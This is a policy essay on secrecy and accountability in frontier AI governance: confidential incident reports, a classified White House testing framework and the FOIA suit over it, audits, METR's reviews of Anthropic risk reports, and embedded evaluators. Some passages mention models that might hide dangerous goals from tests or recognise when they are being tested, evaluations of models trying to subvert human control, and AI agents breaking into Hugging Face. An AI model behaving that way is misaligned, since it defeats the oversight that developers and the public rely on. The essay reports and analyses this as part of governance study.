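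The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created the Aviation Safety Reporting System so that pilots, controllers and others could report mistakes and near misses. NASA has run the system since 1976 because the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, and it recognised that people would report more readily to another agency. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

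NASA has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will admit mistakes under these conditions. This doesn't prove that they would have stayed silent otherwise, since nobody ran the system without those conditions for comparison. The public can still learn what happened despite the confidentiality, because NASA removes pilots' names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database, including the pilots' own descriptions of their mistakes.

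The US nuclear industry is more secretive. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends teams, including staff from other plants, to inspect each plant roughly every two years. The institute grades the plant and shares the grades with the heads of the other companies, but not with the public. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought that this peer pressure had made plants considerably safer. Executives didn't want their peers to see them ranked last, and they knew that another accident anywhere could ruin the whole industry.

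The Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group, tried to get some of the reports on plant events that the institute had given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute argued that plant staff would be less frank if they expected publication. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington let the commission withhold the reports because the institute had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally release them. The judges worried that the government might otherwise stop receiving such information.

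Private criticism doesn't always work, though. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had privately criticised the plant's management for years. People who lived nearby couldn't add to the pressure, because they didn't know about the criticism.

### What airlines and nuclear plants must make public

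Neither industry relies on confidential reports alone. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates whether or not the airline agrees. It usually publishes a preliminary report within about a month, and later a full report with the probable cause and recommendations. To protect some candour, the law lets the board publish a transcript of the relevant cockpit conversation but not the recording, and nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

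Nuclear plants have to notify the regulator of specified events within one, four or eight hours, depending on the type of event. The regulator posts most of these notices on its website, usually by the next working day, with the name of the plant. Many describe minor problems, such as a backup pump that failed a test. The posted notices omit security-sensitive details.

Incident reports under SB 53 are compulsory, like the nuclear notices, but California will not publish them. SB 53 keeps reports confidential, as the aviation system does, but lacks most of what makes that system useful. It mostly requires reports only after an injury, whereas pilots report near misses. NASA publishes what pilots wrote, while California will publish only combined figures. The aviation system also protects individuals who admit mistakes, but SB 53's incident rules keep the company's report secret whether or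 not any employee was frank in it.

OpenAI's procedure, like the aviation system, lets employees flag near misses, but they report to their own company, which also decides what to publish. OpenAI also commissioned and published an independent report on the Hugging Face attack, though it was itself the company under investigation. A developer with more to hide might not have commissioned one.

The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is strong for what an engineer tells colleagues about her own mistake, but weak for the four items in an SB 53 report. The law already requires the developer to supply those items, and nobody has to confess to anything to give a date and a plain statement of what happened. California could publish the items with the company's name once any security hole is closed, and keep interviews and internal messages confidential. Companies might respond with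 vaguer statements, but the state could ask for more detail in private.

California's plan to anonymise the information would also be harder to carry out than NASA's. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a description of a missed altitude reveals little about who was flying. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an anonymous account of hundreds of agents breaking into a site that hosts AI tools would immediately identify OpenAI. To keep the company anonymous, the state would have to remove most of the useful details.

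## What happens when a government keeps its testing rules secret?

California keeps companies' incident reports confidential, but its law on when companies must report is public. The White House has been more secretive and has not published even its rules for testing frontier models before release.

### What the order classified

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of it concerns cyber defence, but one section gave several agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

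The agencies had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's hacking ability and sets the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model has reached that threshold. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early.

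The government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before those partners get it, and the public may wait longer. If a developer plans to give a model to a few banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September. An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq. This section of the order also cannot be used to create a mandatory licence.

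Only the benchmarking process is classified under the order. The White House simply chose not to release the rest.

| Item | Secrecy under the order | What the public has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking method | Classified | It measures advanced cyber capabilities |
| Text of the framework | Not classified | Its title, date and length, and some leaked details |
| Trusted partners | Not classified | No official list |
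| Developers taking part | Not classified | Whatever they choose to announce |
| Results of reviews | Agencies share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Whatever the government or developers choose to announce |

It is less clear whether the threshold itself is classified, because the order applies that word to the process that sets it.

### Who has read the framework?

*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. On 3 August, a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the deadline, and that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

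The next day, officials went over the text with a group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Semafor reported that officials nevertheless told the companies they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. It reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer doesn't publish) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. But it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and restrict its own employees from using it. The range of models covered may already have changed, because The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that officials were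 considering adding open models.

If these reports are accurate, the framework is unclear as well as unpublished. A company that has read it may still not know whether its next model is covered, and would have to ask the government.

The public also lost an existing source of information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian unit that tests models for the government, used to publish some of its assessments. In June, officials told it to stop publishing them while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which cites people familiar with the matter.

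### The American rule against secret law

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires agencies to publish some documents even if no one requests them. Agencies must print their general rules, policies, legal interpretations and procedures in the Federal Register. They must also post online their final opinions in individual cases and any staff manuals that affect the public. If an agency fails to print a rule that belongs in the Federal Register, it can't use the rule against someone who had no actual notice of it.

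The leading case on secret law is *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1975. The National Labor Relations Board's general counsel decides whether to prosecute employers and unions for unfair labour practices. Sears wanted the general counsel's memoranda explaining these decisions to regional staff. The board relied on Exemption 5 to withhold them. That exemption protects privileged communications within and between agencies, such as legal advice and discussion before a decision.

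The court ruled that the board had to release any memorandum that ended a case by refusing to prosecute, because it explained a final decision. The board could withhold memoranda instructing staff to go ahead with a case, since these were a lawyer's preparation for a trial. The court explained that the reasons an agency adopts for its decisions are its "working law", and that Congress had a strong aversion to secret law.

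An agency can't avoid this rule by calling its documents informal. In *Coastal States Gas Corp. v. Department of Energy* (1980), the department wanted to withhold memoranda in which its lawyers told auditors how to apply fuel-price regulations, arguing that the memoranda were only advice. The federal appeals court in Washington ordered their release because the auditors relied on them in practice.

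The working-law doctrine mainly limits Exemption 5. It doesn't override Exemption 1, which covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national security. A government therefore has a much better chance of keeping a rule secret if it can classify it.

### Does a voluntary framework count as law?

The White House can argue that it doesn't need to publish its testing rules because developers can refuse to take part. The order sets no penalty for refusing and explicitly avoids creating a licence. On this view, the framework is closer to a standing offer than to a statute, and governments don't publish every offer they make to a company.

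But FOIA's publication duties cover statements of policy, procedures and staff instructions that affect the public, as well as commands. The memoranda in *Sears* didn't order employers or unions to do anything either, but they showed how an official used his discretion, and people outside the agency had to accept the result.

The framework seems to contain rules of that kind. If it guides officials in choosing trusted partners, it affects companies that never agreed to it. Suppose two security firms compete for the same clients, and officials approve only one for early access to a model that finds software flaws. The other firm may lose clients because of a rule it can't read.

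According to Mondaq's legal commentary, voluntary participation could become close to mandatory in practice, because developers that refuse risk scrutiny from national security officials and damage to their reputations. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime".

Developers had a recent reason to worry. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. The framework didn't exist yet, but a developer deciding whether to cooperate would surely remember the suspension. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*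 (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply.

On balance, the rules for choosing partners and deciding which models are covered look like working law, since officials apply them to other people. The terms on which a developer lends its model to the government look more like a contract. No court has yet made this distinction for the framework.

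### Protect Democracy's request

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government in the United States, asked four agencies for the rules. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) sought the framework's text, its legal authority and the companies involved. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse through which AI companies and others coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities.

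The group asked for faster processing, which agencies must grant if a news-gathering organisation shows an urgent need to inform the public. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office responsible for the framework, replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources", according to Protect Democracy's court filing (2026). Protect Democracy appealed two days later and sued all four agencies on 1 September.

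In its complaint, Protect Democracy claims that the government has built a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and has not identified any legal basis for it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), on the group's website, goes further and claims that there is no legal authority "of any kind". That is harder to establish, since the government may have an authority it hasn't disclosed.

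The group asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order, that would have required the agencies to finish their searches by 15 September and hand over any non-exempt records by 30 September. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) gives three reasons for the hurry:

- Congress was about to decide whether to renew a law that shields companies from liability when they share cyber information. GOLD EAGLE depends on that law.
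- New models were going through review under the undisclosed rules every few weeks.
- State legislators, investors and independent testers were making decisions without knowing what the federal rules required.

The motion was about speed. Even if the judge had granted it, the agencies could still have argued that the records were exempt.

Protect Democracy also said it didn't want classified information. It left the benchmarks and thresholds out of its request and asked for what it called the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture". This was a sensible way to avoid the government's best argument, provided the framework really was unclassified.

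### The government withholds everything

In a joint status report to the court on 15 September, the group narrowed its request to four categories: the text, the trusted partners, the legal authority and the terms of GOLD EAGLE. It no longer asked for a list of participating developers.

On 30 October, the cyber director's office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. The table is based on Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises the government's letter and its index of withheld documents.

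| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs who the trusted partners are, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 3 covers material that another statute protects, and Exemption 4 covers confidential business information.

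The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported at the start of November that the refusal came despite an agreement in September. The refusal may not have broken that agreement, because if the two sides agreed only on which records the agencies would look for, the government could still claim that every record was exempt.

The government wrote in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is surprising after the official's remark in August. The official may have been wrong, or may have been speaking loosely about a document that was already partly classified. Officials may also have classified it after the request arrived, which US rules allow under stricter procedures. In any case, the government now treats the entire framework as classified, and Protect Democracy had said it didn't want classified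 material.

A judge doesn't have to accept this. In FOIA cases, courts review an agency's decision from scratch and the agency has to justify it, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explains in another case. But judges know less about hacking than the NSA does, and they usually defer to officials on what would harm national security.

The claim under Exemption 5 looks weaker. The government relies on the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice, but the framework doesn't obviously fall under any of them. It is meant to tell companies how a program works, and officials have shown it to some of them. In August 2026, a court let agencies withhold parts of a report to the White House budget office because they were proposals still under review, according to Law.co's *National Public Radio, Inc. v. National Public Radio, Inc* (2026).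 The government could argue that the framework is also still changing, and Forlini (2026) described the text at the August meeting as the "current draft". But the White House had called it complete, and OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review by early September, so officials seem to have been using it.

The administration made a similar claim when it invoked presidential privilege to withhold a memo by the then attorney general, Pam Bondi, on whether Trump could accept a jet from Qatar. A White House official told the Los Angeles Times that cabinet secretaries' advice to the president is privileged (*Trump administration invokes executive privilege*, 2026). That argument fits the Bondi memo much better than it fits a framework written for AI companies.

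In a closer case from 2013, a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the White House had sent to many agencies. The government had invoked the presidential communications privilege, and the judge criticised what she saw as governing by secret law. Her decision doesn't bind other judges, and it wouldn't help Protect Democracy overcome a valid classification.

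For Exemption 3, the government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber-threat information that companies and others share with it. That law doesn't seem to cover seven pages of the government's own rules. The government also says it can't separate out even one passage for release. But the published order already describes the 30-day access period and the three things developers can do under the framework, so releasing any passages that repeat this would reveal nothing new.

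The government's strongest Exemption 5 claim is for the draft executive order, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's lawyers and dates from before Trump signed the final version. But the draft is the only record the government listed about the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, so the public still doesn't know which statute, if any, the White House relies on. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told CBS News that people have a right to know how the government interprets the law.

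In the index, the earliest message about trusted partners is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore approving partners before they had finished the framework meant to govern the process, so releasing it wouldn't explain those first choices.

### The case for secrecy

Officials have said they are keeping the framework private for national security and because it is still evolving. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* also reports that the White House argued parts of the evaluation have to stay secret.

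The security argument for secrecy is convincing in the case of the benchmark. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A developer that knew the test questions could also train its model to score just below the threshold and avoid a review.

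There is a reasonable case for hiding the names of trusted partners too. These organisations have early access to models that are unusually good at breaking into computers, and criminals and foreign spies could use a public list to work out where to look for one. The government gives a more commercial reason, that it derived the names from developers' confidential customer lists. Neither reason applies to the criteria for choosing partners, because officials could publish a rule such as "operators of power grids that meet this security standard" without naming any company.

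The argument that the rules are too immature to publish also has some merit. Nobody has much experience measuring what a frontier model can do to a well-defended network, and a threshold chosen in August may look wrong by December. If officials had published it, companies might have built their release plans around it and complained about every change. But AI developers regularly publish new versions of their safety frameworks, and the government could also date its text and revise it. Early publication would let outsiders point out mistakes while they are still easy to fix.

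Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Protect Democracy takes a similar position, although the two groups are not natural allies. To justify keeping the procedure secret, the government would need to explain what an attacker could learn from it, and it has not done so in its public statements so far.

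### Who gains and who can check

Companies that have read the framework can plan for it. Suppose a small developer wants to release a model in October. If the model is covered, the developer may want to leave 30 days for the government, find a high-security environment and keep most of its engineers away from the model. A large competitor that attended the August meeting can prepare for these steps. The small developer may find out about them only when it asks, perhaps after it has promised customers a release date.

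Fortune (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. Semafor also reported concern in the industry that companies might stay out of the process if officials hadn't briefed them, because they would know too little about it. Secrecy would then make the testing less effective, because the government would test fewer models.

Protect Democracy makes the more serious allegation that hidden criteria could let officials favour companies that donate to the president's causes. It offers no evidence that this has happened under the framework. But the public can't tell whether officials are choosing partners this way, so even honest officials cannot clear themselves of suspicion.

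Hickok mainly objects that nobody outside the process has a formal role in checking it. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. CBS News points out that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or admit that a review took place. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency either.

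The White House has been more open about other AI policies. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord there in September, and its single page of text is public. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its contents.

Congress may get the framework before the public does. FOIA's exemptions don't allow an agency to withhold documents from Congress, although a president can claim executive privilege. Democrats won both chambers in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January. If the framework really is classified, they may be able to read it but not tell anyone what it requires.

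## Who can check the rules that are not published?

Auditors, invited reviewers and employees can read internal AI company policies that the public can't. Many of them, like a committee chair who reads a classified framework, can't describe what they've read. Contracts mostly decide what they may say, although California law protects some employees who speak to the authorities.

### The case for auditing

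*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more documents would not be enough, because many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and often take an expert to interpret. But people are right to distrust companies that check their own work, given how badly this has gone in other industries. The paper proposes giving independent outsiders deep, secure access to confidential information so that they can check the company's claims against it and publish their conclusions.

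These auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal deployments, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They would compare what they find with the company's stated policies, the law and industry best practice.

At the invented company, an auditor could read the note that sets the filter's pass mark at 95%. She could ask the engineers whether their 100 test attempts resembled real attacks. She could find the exception that the executive signed in the release records.

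Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly speak only about a particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's word, and it covers risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
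- **Level 3** would take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted. It isn't yet feasible.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Auditors' access should increase with the level and scope of the audit. It can include a model's internals, records of training and computing use, governance records and interviews with staff. If material is too sensitive to share widely, a few of the auditors could read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

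Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that review AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from greater demand for audits. That is a reason to be careful about their recommendations. But the basic argument is that nobody can find an unpublished exception by reading a website, and that doesn't depend on who makes it.

State legislators have been slower to require audits than disclosure. California removed independent audits from SB 53 before passing it, but Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California's SB 813, in its 2025 version, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report misconduct by auditors.

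An annual audit could miss a lot. Anthropic's policy changed four times in the five months after February 2026, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want companies to combine periodic audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after a major release or incident.

### What METR could confirm about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has invited METR to review several of its risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a small team examined a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work in ways that later lead to catastrophe. The team read the full text, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and asked more than two dozen questions in a shared Slack channel.

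METR found that Anthropic had given fairly accurate reasons for the five redactions. Four were labeled "intellectual property", though one of these was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. METR thought publishing the passages would have some downside for Anthropic and tell the public little more about the risk. The exception was part of one passage, which METR thought Anthropic could have released with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

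METR also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it was less sure about some of the supporting claims. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the model could hide dangerous goals from its tests. METR marked this claim "uncertain", partly because the model might recognise when it is being tested. METR said it would have been less confident overall if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

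Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of the review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommends the earlier review, which covers the report as METR first received it.

However, the report omitted various things that METR had learned in private, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included them. A company can therefore get a good mark for its redactions while keeping an important rule in a document it never meant to publish.

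### How Anthropic decided that a threshold was not crossed

A second review gave the public more information about an internal procedure. Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for models that could automate research, but readers couldn't tell from the policy how the company would decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it. The company based its decision mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

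Anthropic gave METR the survey questions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, which few people would call a very low risk, the survey would still have found that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

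Five of the 16 had given a higher answer at first. Anthropic asked those five what they meant, and reported that none of the 16 participants thought the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate number was 15 of 16. It also worried that following up only with people who gave alarming answers could push them towards reassuring ones, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

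METR considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the model's record in public use. This is more useful to readers than a bare statement that Anthropic had complied with its policy, because they can see how the company applied the threshold and object to the method.

### When the reviewer can't show the evidence

The next assessment was much harder for readers to check. In the autumn of 2026, METR used confidential data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

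METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

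Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a serious safety argument, but it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, so it would be more convincing if someone outside the company had the final say over what to remove.

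The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that, as of 15 July, catastrophic risk from its models was low. However, METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can see that people could disagree about how to apply the threshold, but they have too little evidence to take a side. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy.

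### Evaluators who work inside the company

Outside evaluators usually get a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing couldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

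On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both companies had first sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. The table shows what they had agreed by late November.

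| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic: Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Model evaluations, simulated attacks and whether models behave as intended | Less than METR |
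| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether safeguards would notice | Public reports, including the limits on its work |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Models during training runs | Its findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| OpenAI: METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Reports to come |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Independent findings for the company and the public |

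Anthropic has come closest to keeping its promise. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Excluding privileged information could matter because a lawyer's memo interpreting an ambiguous clause in a safety framework may well be privileged.

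OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI announced it as a pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The six people from Apollo Research will stay for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). ITPro reports that, depending on the assignment, the assessors can get access to source code, training data and unfinished models, and can talk with the responsible researchers.

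Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that nobody in the programme can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

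Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since the assessors, unlike most employees, can speak only to approved staff and can't read their messages. The four assignments also mostly cover models, tests and monitoring. None covers how managers decide on a release, so the assessors may never learn which standard GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

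OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions the accord. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes it as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord does not specify who pays, how much access evaluators get or whom they report to. A six-week study of one set of tests could satisfy that wording as easily as a full audit of the company.

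### What employees can report

Employees can already see internal policies because they apply them every day. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a problem or to prevent such reports by contract. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

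The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, to federal authorities, to their managers or to colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly updates to officers and directors.

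Suppose a safety engineer at the invented company learns that management has quietly lowered the mark for the filter from 95% to 60%. The published framework still promises only "adequate" safeguards. SB 53 protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe that 60% violates this promise or creates a specific and substantial danger. Showing that the company broke or weakened an internal policy isn't enough, so vague published wording makes it riskier for her to speak. The executive's exception would be an easier case, because it plainly broke a published promise.

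This part of SB 53 wouldn't cover a salesperson who came across the same exception. California's general whistleblower law might protect her, because it covers employees who report violations of the law and SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its framework. SB 53 wouldn't give her or the engineer the same protection for going to a newspaper. The public would learn little from a report to the state, because these reports are exempt from the public-records law. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised, combined information about them each year.

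SB 53 also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people employees may report to. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the employees shared and what the policies allowed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, embedded evaluators may hear less from the employees who best know where they should look.

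In 2025, whistleblowing advocates launched Publish Your Policies, a campaign that asks AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it graded that had published its policy in full. OpenAI had done so after journalists revealed that it pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. SB 53 now requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but not to publish the policies.

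It is hard to see a good reason for keeping a whistleblowing policy secret. An attacker gains nothing from knowing who receives complaints. If the policy were public, someone considering a job at the company could check whether it promises to protect employees who report problems. Lawyers and advocates could also identify clauses that discourage reporting, and point them out before an employee has to rely on the policy.

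### Can outsiders trust the checkers?

The most obvious worry is that an auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to go easy on it. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts, and in 2002 Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies.

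Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on this one client. But a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, and this partnership seems to be the kind of business they meant.

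Nonprofits can avoid the problem by using their own funding, and Anthropic is discussing such arrangements. There may not be enough charitable money to examine every developer, though, and companies still choose whom to invite, so even a self-funded evaluator can lose access if it is too critical. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend overseeing AI auditors through a body like the one Congress created after Enron. They also recommend standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit.

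Confidentiality terms are another worry, though there has been progress. Anthropic could have vetoed both of METR's reviews of Opus 4.6, but it has no veto over METR's embedded team. The four companies in METR's early 2026 pilot had no right to approve METR's industry-wide report, though METR says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A reviewer's right to describe its own limits is especially valuable, because when METR reports that it couldn't show its best evidence, readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

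Better contracts don't help with vague criteria. If an auditor judges whether safeguards are "adequate" by the company's internal standard, management still decides what counts as adequate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria. This makes the audit more independent, but if the auditor keeps her criteria confidential, the public can't read those either.

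### Knowing the verdict without knowing the rule

Suppose the invented company's auditor reports in 2028 that its safeguards comply with its policy. That year the internal mark is 95%, and the filter stops 96 of 100 attempts. In 2029 management lowers the mark to 60%, the filter stops 70, and the auditor again reports compliance. Both reports are true, but 30 in 100 attempts now succeed instead of 4. People who read only the reports would think nothing had changed.

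An auditor's verdict is enough for a reader who accepts the rule and only wants to know whether the company followed it. Most airline passengers are content to know that a plane passed its inspection. But aviation regulators publish their airworthiness rules, so engineers and pilots' unions can argue that a rule is too weak. If a rule is unpublished, only the company, the auditor and perhaps a regulator can make that argument.

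An auditor can narrow the difference by publishing her criteria and saying whether they are weaker than at the last audit. She could do this without revealing the test questions or how the filter works. For the invented company, the 2029 report would need one more sentence: "The company lowered its requirement from 95% to 60%."

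## Should safety rules be written in detail or left to judgement?

An auditor can report that a company has lowered its requirement from 95% to 60% only if somebody wrote down a number. If the company's internal policy also says only "adequate", she has no fixed requirement to compare from year to year. Legal theorists call the number a rule and the word "adequate" a standard. In the usual example, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule and a ban on excessive speed is a standard. The term "standard" is a bit confusing here, because the technical standards that ISO sells can contain plenty of rules.

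### When does somebody decide what the words mean?

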